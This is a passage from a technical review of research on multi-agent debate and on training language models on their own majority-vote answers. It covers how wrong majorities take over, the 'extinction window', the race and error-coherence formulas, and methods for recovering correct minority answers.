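Varied starting answers improved debate on MMLU, but it still scored below the vote. Debate with trained confidence beat the vote in all four comparisons, though by less than a point on MMLU. Some of that gain may come from the training itself, which included MMLU questions. To check this, the researchers trained other agents to pick the best answer from a discussion, without rewarding accurate confidence. On GPQA, which was not used in training, these agents scored 35.3% for Qwen and 35.0% for Llama with varied starting answers. Both scores are within a point of the results with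 trained confidence, so learning to choose between answers may matter more on GPQA than reporting confidence. On MMLU, confidence added one to two points.

Training for debate produced larger gains in mathematics. Liu and colleagues had a model answer a problem several times, showed it two of its own answers and rewarded it for reaching the correct one. They compared this with ordinary training, in which the model only solved problems alone. Five agents then answered problems from four mathematics sets, debated for one round and voted. After ordinary training, debate lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-8B groups from 54.2% to 53.6%. After training on pairs of the model's most common conflicting answers, debate raised it from 56.7% to 61.6%. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B gained much less from debate, 1.7 points after debate training and 0.8 points after ordinary training.

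On three of the four sets, the trained agents' accuracy rose in the early rounds and then declined, as predicted. On the fourth, the trained 4-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with debate than with the vote. Two of the sets have only 30 problems each, so the exact sizes of the gains are uncertain.

Even when debate helps, it may not be the best use of extra computing. The same trained Qwen3-8B model averaged 65.0% when it voted over 32 independent answers per problem (four on the largest set), compared with 61.6% for the five-agent debate. The debate used only ten answers per problem, so the comparison is not at equal computing, but it shows that debate can beat a vote over five answers and still score below a larger vote.

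Another option is to discuss only the questions on which a model seems unsure. In the system built by Yoa and colleagues, one agent answers first. If the model gave a low probability to any part of the answer, or spread its probability over many alternatives, the agent consults other agents one at a time and revises. On 500 mathematics problems, groups running on Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 87.2% with this method, 86.4% with a vote of seven answers, and 74.8% with ordinary debate. The selective method used about a fifth as many tokens as the vote and a tenth as many as the debate. On 198 hard science questions it scored 65.2%, against 62.7% for the vote, a difference of about five questions. The saving in tokens is therefore much clearer than the gain in accuracy. The method also depends on the model being unsure when it is wrong, because the other agents are never consulted about a confident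 mistake.

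## What happens when a model is trained on its own majority answer?

In majority-vote training, a developer trains a model on the answer it gives most often, so the result of one vote influences the next. The method needs no answer key, which makes it attractive for questions that nobody has answered yet.

### The training loop

*TTRL* samples 64 responses to each question from a model, treats the most frequent answer as correct, and trains the model on 32 of those responses. Each response gets a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the majority answer and 0 otherwise. A reinforcement learning algorithm then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The model goes through the same small set of questions 10 to 80 times, depending on the set.

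The model's samples act as a group, and each sample is rewarded only if it gives the group's most common answer. If that answer has 45% of the votes and another has 35%, samples with the first answer receive the full reward and samples with the second receive none.

### How a wrong answer takes over one question

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, describe the update through each answer's logit, the score from which the model computes the answer's probability. If the samples match the model's probabilities and the winning answer has probability p_L, its logit rises by

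ηp_L(1 − p_L),

and the logit of any other answer with probability p falls by ηp·p_L, where η is the size of the step.

Suppose a model gives one wrong answer to a question 45% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time and another wrong answer 20% of the time. With η = 1, a much larger step than real training would use, the probabilities change as follows if the leading answer wins every vote:

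| Answer | Start | 1 update | 3 updates | 5 updates | 10 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading wrong answer | 45% | 54% | 71% | 82% | 91% |
| Right answer | 35% | 28% | 17% | 11% | 5% |
| Other wrong answer | 20% | 17% | 12% | 8% | 4% |

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle, in which training rewards a wrong but popular answer, which then gets more votes each round.

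The right answer could still win the first vote by luck. In 64 random samples, it would beat the leading wrong answer about 18% of the time. If it did, the same rule would put it ahead by 43% to 38%. If it lost, its chance of winning the second vote would be less than 1%.

### What the average score hides

Majority-vote training often raises accuracy by a lot. In the original experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and from 31.1% to 54.9% on average across four sets of questions. Its single answers after training were right more often than its majority votes over 64 answers had been before training, so the model must have done more than learn to repeat its initial majority answers.

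The method worked less well on problems the model was less able to solve. When the researchers trained a smaller model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, accuracy rose by 45 percentage points on the easiest level and 17 on the hardest.

*TTRL* offers an explanation for why the method can work even when most majority answers are wrong. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the majority answer was right on only 37% of the questions, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The model's answers were so scattered that the most frequent one made up only 16.6% of them on average. Most of the other answers were also wrong, so their reward of 0 was correct.

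This protection depends on the answers being scattered. In the 45–35–20 example, a vote for the leading wrong answer gives the correct reward to only 20% of the responses. Reward accuracy also overstates the signal's usefulness, because a wrong vote reinforces only a wrong answer.

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, looked for damage by following each question through training. They combined results for three models on MATH-500 and AIME 2025. On 21.6% of the questions, a model that had usually been right became much less accurate, and on only 0.7% did it learn to answer a question it had almost never got right. Average scores rose all the same. These are the figures for MATH-500 alone:

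| Model | Questions degraded | Questions learned | Score before training | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.8% | 0.2% | 43.9% | 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.8% | 0.6% | 77.2% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 0.4% | 52.9% | 89.1% |

Most of the damage was in the weakest model, so the combined figure says little about stronger ones.

The categories also make learning look rarer than it was. A question counts as degraded if accuracy starts at 50% or more and falls by over 20 points, but as learned only if accuracy starts below 15% and reaches at least 50%, so a rise from 20% to 90% does not count. The starting accuracy is an average over the first three checkpoints, so it may already include some gains from training. Qwen3-4B's score rose by 36 points even though only 0.4% of questions counted as learned, so the categories miss most of its improvement. Lin and colleagues call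 the gains largely "an illusion of learning", which is a stronger claim than these counts support.

The size of Llama's losses is also uncertain. Its accuracy on degraded questions fell by 63 points on average, and it almost never answered another 36% of the questions correctly. Given these figures, its final average should be below about a third, yet the reported score is 52.1%. The score and the counts may come from different points in training. The study is therefore good evidence that a rising average can hide serious losses, but weaker evidence of their size.

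### The extinction window

On the MATH-500 questions that Llama ended up getting wrong, the right answer won the vote in about 58% of early updates, but in almost none by the last third of training. Lin and colleagues call the early period, when the right answer can still compete, the "correct-answer extinction window". If a wrong answer held the majority when this period ended, the right answer rarely recovered.

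A developer without an answer key can still measure how often the majority answer changes, which Lin and colleagues call the flip rate. It was high until one answer dominated, then fell before the test score visibly dropped. For Llama on MATH-500, the right answer made up 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high and 3.3% after the flip rate collapsed.

Their remedy, TTRL-Guard, measures how often each question's majority answer has changed over the last five updates, and intervenes in three ways:

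- It reduces the reward while the majority answer is unstable. If the answer changed in two of the five updates, the reward falls by at least 20%.
- If the flip rate is above 30%, it gives a small reward to any minority answer with at least a quarter of the samples.
- If answers once competed but one now has more than half of the samples on average, it skips the update 70% of the time. It skips no more than a quarter of the questions at any step.

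With these changes, Llama's accuracy fell by any amount on 28.0% of MATH-500 questions, down from 60.2%. Average scores across four sets improved less, from 24.1% to 29.2% for Llama, 42.3% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B. SCOPE, another remedy that also uses the model's confidence, scored slightly higher with Llama, at 29.6%.

None of the three interventions distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. A small reward for minority answers also protects wrong ones, and skipping updates also slows learning on questions where the right answer has just become the majority. According to Lin and colleagues, the remedy works best when the model starts out right 30–70% of the time. It can do little if the right answer hardly ever appears, and it is hardly needed if that answer dominates from the start. The thresholds may need adjusting for each set of questions.

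### Full agreement, no right answers

In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on its own majority answers to the 30 problems of AIME 2025, going through the set 240 times. The majority answer was wrong on nearly every problem throughout training, yet the share of samples that agreed with it rose towards 100% while accuracy fell to zero.

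This model was right only 0.8% of the time before training, so its accuracy could not fall much. A loss on easier questions is more informative. Ordinary majority-vote training cut its accuracy from 39.5% to 10.9% on 1,351 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. The 7-billion-parameter version improved from 72.4% to 76.1% on the same questions.

Drawing more samples makes the majority vote more consistent, but it doesn't correct a wrong majority. For a question with two possible answers, Wang and colleagues split the error into whether the model's more common answer is wrong and the chance that the vote picks the less common one. More samples reduce only the second part, so they make a correct majority less likely on a question the model usually gets wrong, as Condorcet's theorem predicts.

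### The race between two close answers

When two answers start close together, a few early votes can decide which one the model ends up giving. Hwang and colleagues worked out the odds in a November 2026 paper. In the simplest case, where each answer has a logit that training can move separately, the runner-up wins with a probability of about

P = Q(g/(σ√η)).

The terms are:

- g is the leader's initial advantage, measured as the difference between the two logits. This equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a lead of 55% to 45% gives g = 0.2.
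- η is the effective step size, the learning rate multiplied by how strongly a change in the weights moves the gap between the two logits.
- σ is the total noise from the votes.
- Q(x) is the chance that a random number from a standard normal distribution is greater than x.

Early votes contribute most to σ, because a lead gained early has more time to grow. With two possible answers, the noise is given by σ² = v/(2r), where v is the variance of the push that one vote gives to the gap, and r is the rate at which a small gap grows on average. With eight samples per vote, v is 0.198 and r is 0.410, so σ is about 0.49. The runner-up's chances are then:

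| Initial split | η = 0.1 | η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 52–48 | 30% | 5% |
| 55–45 | 10% | Almost 0% |
| 60–40 | 0.5% | Almost 0% |

Smaller steps make the initial leader more likely to win, because the model averages over more votes before either answer gets far ahead. The formula doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so noise can make an answer that starts second win just as easily when it is wrong as when it is right.

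In a real network, the answers share weights, so an update to one logit also moves the others. Training pushes down the answers that are far behind, and this drags down whichever of the two leaders shares more of its weights with them. Hwang and colleagues call this effect spillover and add it to the formula as a term B:

P = Q((g + B)/(σ√η)).

B is the total spillover, with early effects again counting most. It helps the leader when positive and the runner-up when negative. For the 55–45 split with η = 0.1, a B of −0.2 cancels the leader's advantage and makes the race even. If B is −0.3 and σ stays the same, the runner-up wins about 74% of the time.

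The formula assumes that no third answer catches up with the first two. The researchers can check this before training, and when the check fails they use a simulation instead.

The researchers tested the theory on three models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, using 500 MMLU-Pro questions for each. Every question had ten lettered options, and the model answered with a single letter. A typical run trained the model on one question until one letter reached a probability of 95%. Before training, they measured how updates to one letter would affect the others and used these measurements to simulate each run 2,000 times.

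To score the predictions, they used the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. On runs whose outcome was uncertain, the scores for the smallest Qwen model were:

| Prediction | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.144 |
| Formula with spillover | 0.146 |
| Formula without spillover | 0.243 |

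The simulations also scored better than a statistical model the researchers had fitted to the actual outcomes. This strongly supports the account of the race, although the predicted probabilities were sometimes too extreme or not extreme enough.

In the runs that continued after a question was decided, no other answer overtook the winner on any of 1,792 questions. It is less clear how well the formula would predict the outcome of long written reasoning, where many different responses can lead to the same answer.

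When the researchers trained the model on sets of 64 questions, the answer that initially led won 68% of the time, compared with 83% when they trained it on each question separately. Simulations had predicted 67% for the joint training. Updates for other questions can therefore change the model's answer to a given question, which matters a great deal for whether a wrong vote does harm.

### Why wrong votes can cancel

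In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue that a wrong majority vote on a question often does little harm to the model's answers to that question. A question's gradient is the direction in which its rewards push the model's weights, and each training step adds up the gradients of a batch of questions. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, and the rest came from the other questions.

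In one experiment, Qwen3-4B was trained on batches of 256 mathematics questions, with 16 responses to each. In the first batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of the questions that could be compared. Training on the majority answers was still expected to make the right answer more likely on 82% of those 76 questions. The wrong votes on them had less effect than what the model learned from the other questions.

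Learning also carried over to questions outside the training set. Of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems, 66 had a wrong majority answer before training. After 20 updates, the majority answer was correct for 13 of these, about three times as many as new samples from an unchanged model would produce by chance.

Whether wrong votes cancel depends on error coherence, the degree to which mistakes on different questions push the weights in the same direction. Mistakes that push in unrelated directions mostly cancel when added together. Wilson and colleagues measure what remains by comparing the majority-vote update with the update that true answers would give. They split the difference into a part along the true update, which only changes the length of the step, and a part at right angles to it, which turns the step. The size of this second part, relative to the true update, is the misdirection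 R:

R² = ε · (s_e²/s_g²) · [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e]/[1 + (B − 1)ρ_g].

Here the symbols mean:

- B is the number of questions in the batch.
- ε is the share of questions with a wrong majority answer.
- s_e is the typical size of the sideways push from a wrong vote, and s_g is the typical size of a question's true gradient.
- ρ_e is the average alignment between the wrong pushes on different questions, and ρ_g is the average alignment between the true gradients.

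If the errors are uncorrelated, ρ_e is zero. The true gradients are correlated, so their sum grows faster with batch size than the sum of the errors does, and R shrinks towards zero whatever the error rate. If ρ_e is above zero, R levels off at ε(s_e/s_g)√(ρ_e/ρ_g) as the batch grows.

For example, suppose 30% of the votes are wrong, s_e equals s_g, and ρ_g is 0.008. If the errors leave the length along the true direction unchanged, the formula gives these angles between the two updates:

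| Questions in the batch | Unrelated errors (ρ_e = 0) | Shared errors (ρ_e = 0.045) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 27° | 29° |
| 256 | 17° | 33° |
| 4,096 | 5° | 35° |

To test the idea, the researchers took responses from Qwen3-1.7B and flipped a given share of the true rewards at random, or about the same share according to response length. The length rule flipped the rewards of the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones. The researchers then estimated the cosine between the resulting update and the update from the true rewards, after removing sampling noise. A cosine of 1 means the updates point in the same direction, 0 means their directions are unrelated, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1.

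| Share of rewards flipped | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

When 30% of rewards are flipped at random, the expected update is only 40% as long but still points in the right direction. When the length rule flips a similar share, the expected update points slightly away from the truth. The number of wrong rewards is nearly the same in both cases, which is convincing evidence that their pattern causes the difference.

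With majority voting on the same responses, 7.5% of rewards were wrong and the cosine was 0.997. Across five models from the Qwen and Llama families, the expected majority-vote and true updates pointed in the same direction within the margin of error. The models' mathematical mistakes were apparently specific to each question.

### True labels still came out ahead

Training on majority votes and training on true answers produced different models after 20 updates, even though the updates agree closely. Wilson and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B on identical questions, one with each kind of reward, and tested both on MATH-500. The majority vote over 64 answers was right 74.7% of the time before training, 77.2% after training with majority-vote rewards, and 84.5% after training with true-answer rewards. The two models were much closer on single answers, where accuracy rose by 23.7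 and 26.2 points respectively. Training on votes had mostly made the model's single answers agree with its majority answer, which was only slightly more accurate than before.

Doubling the batch to 512 questions did not clearly help. The gap after ten updates was similar, but it was smaller than the differences between repeated runs.

Small errors may build up over time. The errors in different updates were nearly unrelated, with an average cosine of 0.03, but their sum grew slightly faster than if their directions had been random. Wilson and colleagues measured this over only nine updates, so a long run could drift considerably further. They also saw the model's answers become much more random after 15 updates of majority-vote training, and did not analyse what happened beyond that.

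### Few questions many times, or many questions once

Differences in their training schedules make Lin's and Wilson's results easier to reconcile. Lin and colleagues used batches of 8 questions and went through each set 30 to 60 times. Wilson and colleagues used batches of 256 from a collection of about 29,000, so 20 updates took only 5,120 questions, with no need to repeat any.

Both differences favour cancellation in Wilson's experiment. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the true gradients begin to dominate the noise only in batches of roughly 40 to 50 questions, and a batch of 8 is well below that. Repetition makes the problem worse, because a question that keeps the same wrong majority for 30 passes pushes the model the same way 30 times, while a wrong vote on a question seen once is only one small push among many. Wilson and colleagues warn that errors may accumulate when training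 returns to the same questions.

Repetition cannot be the whole explanation, since the schedule that harmed Llama did almost no damage to Qwen3-4B. A model that is already right on most questions has fewer wrong majorities to reinforce. Neither study trained the same model on both schedules, so the effect of the schedule is still an inference.

Training on more questions can also be risky if something pulls the answers in the same direction. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found that training was stable with 128 questions or fewer, but with 512 or more, models' rewards rose without their accuracy improving. Ding (2026) sets out to explain these results in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*. In the extreme case, the model gives the same answer to every question. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that if a model answered "0" to every mathematics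 problem, that answer would win every vote.

Ding models each question as a choice between two answers, with half the questions starting out in favour of each. A question's logit has two parts,

z = u + λw,

where u belongs to that question alone, w is common to all of them, and λ is the strength of the common part. A tendency to prefer one particular number would be part of w. With three samples per vote, the average push towards an answer with probability p is proportional to

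F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

This is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below, so each question moves towards its own majority answer. With N questions, each receives only 1/N of the training, but all of them push the common part. Adding questions therefore slows the individual movement but not the common one. A small common bias grows as long as most questions are undecided, with p between 21% and 79%, and fades once they are more decided than that.

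Collapse begins when the common bias has enough time to reverse the questions on the other side. This happens above a critical number of questions, approximately

N_c = ln(1/δ)/(λ² ln(F*/F₀)),

where δ is the initial size of the common bias, F₀ is the push at the start of training, and F* is the largest value the push can take. In Ding's simulations, the transition came when ln(1/δ) was effectively about 2.6. With λ = 0.1, this gives a critical number of about 500 questions if the model starts with a 62–38 preference on each one, and about 4,500 if it starts at 73–27. Doubling λ cuts both numbers to a quarter.

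A varied set of questions therefore protects a model only if its mistakes are varied too. Hwang's experiments are consistent with a common pull, because training on questions together changed how often each letter won, closely matching the simulations. Wilson's runs may have avoided collapse because their common pull was weak or because they ended early.

Ding tested the cause directly in a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. Removing the common direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. Predictions made from the network's initial state underestimated how often collapse would happen. Ding also rewarded the network for using all possible answers equally often. This stopped one answer from taking over but did not preserve accuracy, because the questions then collapsed together in a different pattern.

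## Can a correct minority answer win without an answer key?

Suppose a model is asked 32 times for the price of a $100 coat after a 20% reduction and then a further 10% reduction. Its answer is $70 in 24 cases and $72, which is correct, in the other 8. On another problem with the same 24–8 split, the majority may be right. A rule that only counts votes treats the two problems alike, so it would get one of them wrong. To choose correct minority answers, a method needs information besides the count. That information has to favour correct answers over wrong ones, which is hard to check without an answer key.

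### What voters expect of each other

Most people asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania say yes, probably because they know it as a large, historic city. The few who know the capital is Harrisburg say no and expect to be outvoted. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, use these expectations. They ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will vote, then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

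In their model of the question, 20 of every 21 people would vote yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and two-thirds vote yes because it is not. Everyone knows these two figures but not which case is real, and everyone starts out thinking that yes is slightly more likely, with odds of 7 to 5. People then treat their own vote as evidence. By Bayes' rule, a yes voter is 2/3 sure of yes and predicts that

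2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 86%

of people will vote yes. A no voter is 5/6 sure of no and predicts 71%. The average prediction is 81%, but only 67% vote yes. "No" gets 33% of the votes against a predicted 19%, so it wins.

Prelec and colleagues pair this with a question about Columbia, which really is the capital of South Carolina. They choose its starting odds so that the votes and the confidence of the voters come out exactly the same:

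| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | No | Yes |
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes share | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

No rule that uses only votes and confidence can get both questions right, even with ideal voters. The predictions tell them apart.

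With real people, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. It cut errors by 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge. It can't help when nobody has the relevant evidence.

Language models make the Philadelphia mistake too. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois over the correct answer, Marie de' Medici, who gets about a third as many views on Wikipedia. But the surprisingly popular rule also needs voters who know the truth and expect to be outvoted, and groups of models rarely seem to contain them. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) asked five open models two-option questions, 25 times each, and had them predict the vote as well as answer. Neither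 the surprisingly popular rule nor four others, including majority voting and weighting by confidence, consistently beat a single answer. The models were better at predicting other models' answers than at identifying the correct ones.

Choosing the answer that the rule rejected was right 80% of the time on a small set of expert-level questions, but this does not make the reversed rule useful. The models' accuracy on that set was only 5.7%, far below guessing, so reversing their usual answers would have scored even higher. On the other sets, the reversed rule did no better than chance.

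In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu had four models judge 871 code-review items. The surprisingly popular rule was about one point less accurate than a plain majority, but it better indicated how far to trust each verdict, with a calibration error at least 21% lower.

In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) offer a reason for the poor accuracy. They use answers to many questions to estimate how often one model chooses an option when another does, rather than asking models for predictions. Suppose two models are always right and two choose at random between two options. When both random models are wrong, the vote is 2–2. Because the accurate models' answers predict each other, the expected number of votes for the right option is 2.33. It gets only 2, so the rule elects the wrong option. Ai and colleagues therefore propose an inverse rule, which bases the expectation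 on the answers that the models did not give. The expectation is then 1.67, and the right option wins. They prove that the right option's expected margin is largest under the inverse rule and smallest under the original one, provided that the models' answers are independent given the right answer and that each model does at least as well as guessing.

Their stronger method gives more reliable models more votes. With K options, a model that is right with probability x gets a weight of

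ln[(K − 1)x/(1 − x)].

With two options, a model that is right 90% of the time gets a vote weight of 2.20 and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the first can outvote five of the second kind. Without an answer key, the researchers estimate each model's accuracy from how often the models agree with each other. On MMLU, weighting votes by these estimates raised the accuracy of a four-model vote from 89.3% to 90.4%, still below the best single model's 91.0%. On questions where at least two of the four models gave the same wrong answer, so that the right one could at best tie, accuracy rose from 17.2% to 24.8%. Two models that share mistakes also agree often, so the method overestimates their accuracy.

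### What survives a disturbance

Du, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Consensus*, look for answers that a model still gives after they have disturbed it. They use the result in place of the majority answer in majority-vote training:

1. Sample a set of answers from the model as usual.
2. Copy the model and give the copy one training step that makes its most confident choices of words less likely.
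3. Sample a second set of answers from the copy.
4. Score each answer by the harmonic mean of its shares in the two sets, 2p₀p₁/(p₀ + p₁), and treat the answer with the highest score as correct.

The change to the copy is temporary, and the original model keeps its weights until the normal training update.

Suppose a wrong answer falls from 0.5 of the samples to 0.05, while the right answer falls only from 0.3 to 0.25. The harmonic mean of the two shares is 2 × 0.5 × 0.05/0.55 = 0.09 for the wrong answer and 2 × 0.3 × 0.25/0.55 = 0.27 for the right one, so the minority answer wins. An ordinary average would tie them at 0.275. The harmonic mean separates them because it is low whenever either share is low.

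The method assumes that correct answers survive the disturbance better than wrong ones. If the right answer had fallen from 0.5 to 0.05 instead, the same formula would have selected the wrong one. The assumption is plausible when several different derivations lead to the right answer, because suppressing one leaves the others. But several derivations can also lead to a common misconception, and the disturbance suppresses whatever the model is most sure of, even when the model is right. Du and colleagues hedge against this by giving half the reward to samples that match the original majority when the method selects another answer.

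They trained three models on about 14,000 mathematics problems and averaged the accuracy over eight benchmarks:

| Model | Untrained | Majority vote | Dual Consensus | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 27.3% | 27.8% | 31.4% | 31.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.0% | 46.4% | 47.4% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.9% | 50.2% | 50.9% | 53.5% |

The gain over voting was large only for Llama, which had hardly benefited from majority-vote training. For the two Qwen models, the gain was a point or less.

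### Similar reasoning and confidence

The samples behind an answer may also differ in how well they support each other. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) links two samples if they give the same answer. The link is stronger if their reasoning uses similar wording and if the model assigned high probabilities to the words it wrote. All samples begin with equal weight. At each step, a sample gains weight if its links give it more support than average and loses weight otherwise. The answer with the most weight at the end becomes the training target.

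This process starts out close to a majority vote. In the coat example, each of the 24 wrong samples has 23 others to support it, and each of the 8 correct ones has 7. If links between correct samples have strength c* and links between wrong ones have strength c_w, the correct group wins only if 7c* is greater than 23c_w. For a correct group of n samples and a wrong group of m, the condition is

c* > [(m − 1)/(n − 1)]c_w.

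For 8 correct samples to win against 24 incorrect ones, the links between the correct samples must be about 3.3 times as strong as those between the incorrect ones. Similar wording alone cannot produce that difference. The similarity score compares word frequencies and ranges from 0.5 to 1, so it can make one group's links at most twice as strong as the other's.

Higher confidence can let the correct minority win by lowering the threshold, which is multiplied by the ratio of the wrong group's average confidence weight to the correct group's. If the correct samples have four times the weight, the threshold drops from 3.3 to about 0.8, and the 8 correct samples can win even if their reasoning is slightly less alike than the wrong group's. In Mehrish and Vascon's formula, a gap of δ in average log-probability per token multiplies the threshold by e^(−δ/τ), where a smaller τ gives confidence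 more influence. The gap they measured was large enough for 8 samples to beat 24.

Across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, training with CoRE raised accuracy by an average of 21.7 points, compared with 20.4 for plain majority-vote training. In the 18 combinations that used models specialised in mathematics, the average gain was 19.9 points with voting, 19.8 with similarity alone, 20.4 with confidence alone and 21.6 with both. Combining similarity and confidence therefore seems to help, but CoRE's overall advantage of 1.3 points over voting is small and individual results vary. The smallest mathematics model reached 77.0% on MATH-500 with CoRE and 71.7% with voting. On GPQA, it did better with voting, and a larger mathematics model did much better with confidence alone. CoRE's clearer advantage may be speed, since it reached the final accuracy of majority-vote training in 54–70% fewer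 steps.

Confidence is misleading when a model is surer of its mistakes than of its correct answers. Training could also create this problem, since a model will probably seem confident in a wrong answer that has won several early votes before confidence can be used to recover the correct one.

### Checking the work

A model can also choose between competing answers by reading the arguments for them. In *PoTRE* (2026), a final model compares the reasoning of four agents. On tasks where a correct agent had been outvoted, the final model recovered the right answer 22% to 41% of the time. A majority vote scores zero on these tasks by definition, so comparing the two methods on these tasks alone favors *PoTRE*. Its net benefit also depends on how many correct majorities the final model overturns.

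Running a calculation gives evidence that does not depend on anyone's opinion of an argument. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, a second model turns the reasoning in each response into a short Python program and runs it. If the output matches the response's answer, that response gets extra votes when the method picks the training target. If each verified response counts for more than three unverified ones, the right answer about the coat wins when its 8 responses pass this check and the 24 wrong ones fail.

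However, the wrong responses might pass, because the check confirms only the arithmetic unless the checking model detects the mistaken set-up. A program that adds the two discounts would compute 100 × (1 − 0.2 − 0.1) and print 70.

The extra votes helped most on hard problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 20.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 15.8% after ordinary majority-vote training. Four other models gained 0.6 to 3.8 points on the same test. When the researchers trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on each difficulty level of MATH-500, accuracy rose from 95.0% to 95.2% on the easiest level and from 47.0% to 49.0% on the hardest. The same idea worked on logic puzzles with a program that checks logical formulas, but it can't help with questions that no available tool can check.

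### Keeping rare answers available

A correct answer that has disappeared from the samples cannot win under any of these rules. Majority-vote training tends to cause such losses, as the work on the extinction window found. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which they were complete. Before training, Qwen3-4B solved 10.0% of the AIME 2024 problems with one try and 32.4% with sixteen. After majority-vote training on those problems, both figures were 16.7%, because the model always solved five of the problems and never solved the other 25.

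Their remedy, EVOL-RL, adds a reward for novelty. It measures how much the reasoning in each response resembles that in the others, then assigns rewards in two separate bands:

- Responses with the majority answer get between 0.5 and 1, with more for unusual reasoning.
- Responses with any other answer get between −1 and −0.5, again with more for unusual reasoning.

The most novel minority response still earns less reward than the least novel majority response, so rewarding novelty never favors a minority answer over the majority one. It only slows the minority answer's disappearance, which leaves time for later samples to change the vote, and it protects unusual wrong answers in the same way.

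EVOL-RL improved single-try accuracy by 5.3 points and sixteen-try accuracy by 11.8 points over ordinary majority-vote training, averaged across two models, three training sets and five benchmarks. Besides its novelty reward, the method includes a bonus for less predictable output and a rule that lets rare, highly rewarded responses become more probable faster. The effect of the novelty reward depended on the training set. When Qwen3-4B trained on AIME 2024, its sixteen-try score on those problems was 40.9% with the full method and 35.6% without the novelty reward. When it trained on MATH-500, removing that reward lowered its AIME score from 43.2% to 27.0%, slightly below the 28.0% from ordinary majority-vote training.

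### Independent views

Another way to correct a model's mistakes is to add a learner that makes different ones. Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell proposed one such method, co-training, in 1998. They used it to recognise the home pages of university courses. One classifier used the words on a page, and another used the words in links pointing to it. Both started from a few labelled pages, and each then labelled more pages for the other to learn from.

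Blum and Mitchell's analysis requires the two views to be conditionally independent, meaning that once a page's true category is known, the words on it give no further information about the links. Suppose the page classifier recognises 80% of course pages. If its mistakes are unrelated to the links, it also recognises 80% of the course pages whose links say "syllabus". The link classifier then learns that "syllabus" indicates a course and can correct the other 20%. But if the page classifier gets 70% of the "syllabus" pages wrong, the link classifier learns the opposite and repeats the mistake. Error coherence matters in majority-vote training for the same reason.

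Language models from different companies do not give fully independent answers, because they receive the same question and were trained on overlapping text. Their errors correlate on ordinary questions, and their choices can correlate even when there is no right answer. When Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models random strings of characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D, the correlations between models reached 0.35. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), which takes one answer from each of several models instead of many from one, likewise treats weakly correlated errors as the decisive condition.

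Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom of the Crowd*, trained four models from different developers on a joint vote. Each model answers a question many times, and its votes are weighted by how often it gives its own most common answer. One model that gives the right answer 90% of the time can beat three that each give the same wrong answer 40% of the time and vary in their other answers. The right answer scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the shared wrong answer scores 3 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.48. An unweighted count would have favoured the wrong answer by 1.2 to 0.9. But if the consistent model is wrong, the same weighting lets its answer beat a correct plurality.

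The weights were reasonable on MATH-500, where a model's consistency and accuracy had a correlation of 0.89 to 0.99. The supporting theory assumes that the models' biases are independent and average to zero, which the evidence on correlated errors contradicts. After training on 700 problems, the group's majority vote averaged 50.9% accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks, up from 48.7%. When each model trained on its own majority answers instead, the group's accuracy fell slightly, to 48.1%. This is modest evidence that training together preserves useful differences between models, or at least reduces them less than training separately does.

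Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, use a subtler signal than a vote. Three small models answer in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and the last response serves as the group's answer. For each earlier response, the method computes

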